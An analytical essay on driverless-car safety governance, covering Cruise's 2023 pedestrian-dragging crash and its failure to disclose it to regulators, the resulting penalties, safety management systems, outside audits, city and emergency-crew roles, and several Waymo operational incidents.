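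Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV and the city's transport, police and fire departments that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging. In the first three meetings, a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video, and staff did not mention the dragging. In the fourth, the video played properly, and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath.

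Cruise's written reports to NHTSA after one day and ten days also left out the dragging. Its press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately, hours after senior members of their team knew this was false. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. If Cruise had answered to only one regulator, the omission might have lasted longer.

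Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Ten months later, in a criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's finding, because Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators and, as Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, worked for both Cruise and General Motors and wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions.

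The penalties were modest:

- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to NHTSA's order, Cruise also amended four crash reports, so the problem probably went beyond this crash. Motor Authority adds that the company had to meet the agency every quarter for at least two years.
- In the criminal case, Cruise paid $500,000 under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave it credit for investigating itself and offering to cooperate.
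- California's utilities commission settled for $112,500, after Cruise had offered $75,000.

That comes to about $2.1 million, which is little compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing permission to carry passengers did Cruise far more harm. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM did not name the crash as the reason, but Cruise had by then gone more than a year without a driverless service while Waymo expanded.

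### What a safety management system adds

A safety management system is a company's set of routines for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the remedy worked. American airlines have had to run one since 2018. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian that year, the National Transportation Safety Board told Uber to finish setting one up. A safety case is the argument that a service is safe enough, and the management system governs what people do each day to keep it that way.

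Part of its purpose is to get bad news to someone who has to act on it. At Cruise, the contractor with the photographs had no such route, and over a week passed before the company interviewed the remote agents. Airlines encourage staff to report their own mistakes by limiting the punishment for mistakes they report. The same protection would make sense for remote agents, because an agent who wrongly tells a car that a school bus has no active signals is unlikely to mention it if admitting it could get him fired.

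Somebody also needs the authority to halt the service. On the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record didn't justify it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Before the crash, Cruise had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But an average is weak evidence about the risk from a known flaw, since any of the company's cars could do the same thing in the same circumstances. A good system sets the conditions for grounding the fleet in advance and gives the decision to someone whose job doesn't depend on growth.

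Favarò and colleagues describe a Waymo programme that monitors the cars in service and can lead to a partial or complete suspension. Waymo has used this power, restricting freeway driving twice in spring 2026. But it was slow to pause during the power cut, and it kept its cars on Austin's roads at school travel times after the district asked it not to. Staying off the road at those hours would have prevented the January violation without a software change.

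Staff should also review near misses, events that could have hurt someone but didn't. Koopman regards Cruise's repeated interference with emergency crews as a warning that the company had removed its safety drivers too early. Waymo might have found a warning in the smaller power cuts that its confirmation check had handled. Suppose that in one cut, ten cars each waited five seconds for an agent, and in another, fifty cars each waited forty seconds. Nobody would have been hurt or even much delayed, but staff could have seen from the trend that several hundred cars would wait much longer.

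The pace of expansion matters because a fleet can outgrow its agents, phone lines and tow trucks even if every car drives well. On 23 October, the day before the suspension, Cruise's request for a larger fleet was still pending with the DMV. A company that takes safety management seriously would have withdrawn the request until it understood the crash.

Cruise had a safety management system, which GM's annual report for 2022 cited to support a promise that "safety will continue to be the gating metric" as the service grew. Having a formal system was clearly not enough. Luu, a software engineer, argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and perhaps more open than usual, but unacceptable in industries where mistakes kill people. That may explain why so many Cruise employees saw nothing urgent to correct.

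### What outsiders can check

Waymo has published more than most companies about who approves a release, but much less about how it runs day to day. Favarò and colleagues write that their criteria depend on responsible safety management, but they leave its details out of scope.

Waymo has also announced audits of its safety case programme and its remote assistance by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. An outside audit is better than an internal review, but it mostly compares a company's procedures with a standard or a published list of good practice. It can confirm that remote assistance agents receive training without showing what happens when several hundred cars request help at once.

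It also matters who commissions a safety audit. Under the European and UN rules, a public authority examines the manufacturer's safety management before it approves the vehicle. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments of safety management, but American operators mostly choose their own auditors and decide what to publish. A certificate would be less informative to outsiders than records of how often staff asked to halt the service, how often managers agreed, and how long the decision took.

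### Fire crews, road crews and cities

Firefighters need to know how to stop a driverless car from moving, how to lift it and whom to call. At the Cruise crash, they used heavy rescue tools to lift the car off the woman. Operators train local departments and give them a phone line, but San Francisco's dispatchers could not count on anyone answering it during the power cut. Crews also have to learn a different vehicle and procedure for each operator. This will become harder as more companies arrive, and a common procedure would help.

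Police can sometimes keep driverless cars out of situations that are difficult for the software to interpret. If the highway patrol had used California's electronic messages to clear driverless cars from Interstate 280 before its traffic break, the Waymo car would not have needed to interpret the patrol cars' movements. Officers clearing debris won't always have time to send a message, so the cars still need to recognise a traffic break.

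Highway agencies know about most road works in advance. The US Department of Transportation has developed a common data format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, for publishing this information. California's highway agency, Caltrans, publishes a feed of lane closures, which includes a code for when a crew puts down its first cone. A planned closure like the one near Burlingame would normally appear there. An operator could keep its cars off that stretch for the whole night, even if the crew started late, though this would slow a few trips. The feed would not help when police close a lane after a crash or when a crew forgets to report. But the data and the car's sensors tend to fail for different reasons, so using both is safer than relying on either alone.

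City governments know about fireworks and parades, and their fire departments are often the first to notice a pattern of problems with driverless cars. California approved wider service in August 2023 despite San Francisco's complaints. A week later, according to Koopman, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger.

London will have the veto over driverless taxis that San Francisco lacked. But if these taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, a city that bans them because residents dislike the noise may end up with more injuries. Cities would probably get most of the benefit of a veto from narrower powers, such as closing streets to the cars during large events and receiving data on every long stop. The power to close streets could have kept Waymo's cars away from the crowds around the Presidio on 4 July 2026.

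### The case for better software

Defenders of an engineering-first approach can point out that operators responded to most of these failures by improving their software. An update reaches every car and lasts, whereas each new agent and firefighter needs training and may forget it. Cruise also fixed its cars this way, and said in its recall notice that the new software would have kept the car still. People can also make things worse, as the remote agent did at the school bus in Austin.

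The injury record supports this view. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, despite the failures in its operations. Nothing Cruise's managers did after the crash could have prevented the woman's injuries, because the car had stopped dragging her within nine seconds.

But Waymo's record doesn't show that engineering is enough, because the company has never relied on engineering alone. Its board can restrict a release, its remote staff advise the cars and its crews retrieve them. Nobody knows what the injury rate would be without those people. Before the crash, managers at Cruise had also made decisions that affected those nine seconds, including letting the car move again without waiting for an agent.

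Software fixes also take time, and the one for police hand signals took almost six months. Until a fix arrives, only people can reduce the risk, by keeping the cars away from places where the fault matters.

The two views explain different cases:

| Case | What software explains | What people and institutions explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car hits the woman | Nearly everything: it did not foresee the Nissan's collision or brake soon enough | Little, unless a safety driver would have braked |
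| Cruise car drags her | The wrong impact location and the map error | The choice not to wait for an agent |
| Cruise loses its permits | The unsafe pullover | The failure to tell regulators about it |
| Waymo cars pass buses in autumn 2025 | The faulty update | Driving on school routes before the fix was proven |
| Waymo car passes a bus in January 2026 | Acting on the agent's answer | The wrong answer, and service during school travel |
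| San Francisco power cut | Too many requests for confirmation | Too few agents, and a late pause |
| Waymo car forgets a hidden police officer | Nearly everything | The slow correction |

The incidents in closed freeway lanes are harder to classify. The cars misjudged cones that a human driver would usually understand, which is an engineering failure. But Paoletto reports that Waymo had tested on California's freeways for years before it carried the public on them. Neither that experience nor the June update kept the cars out of closed lanes. For now, the regulator's ban and Waymo's own suspension of freeway driving keep them out.
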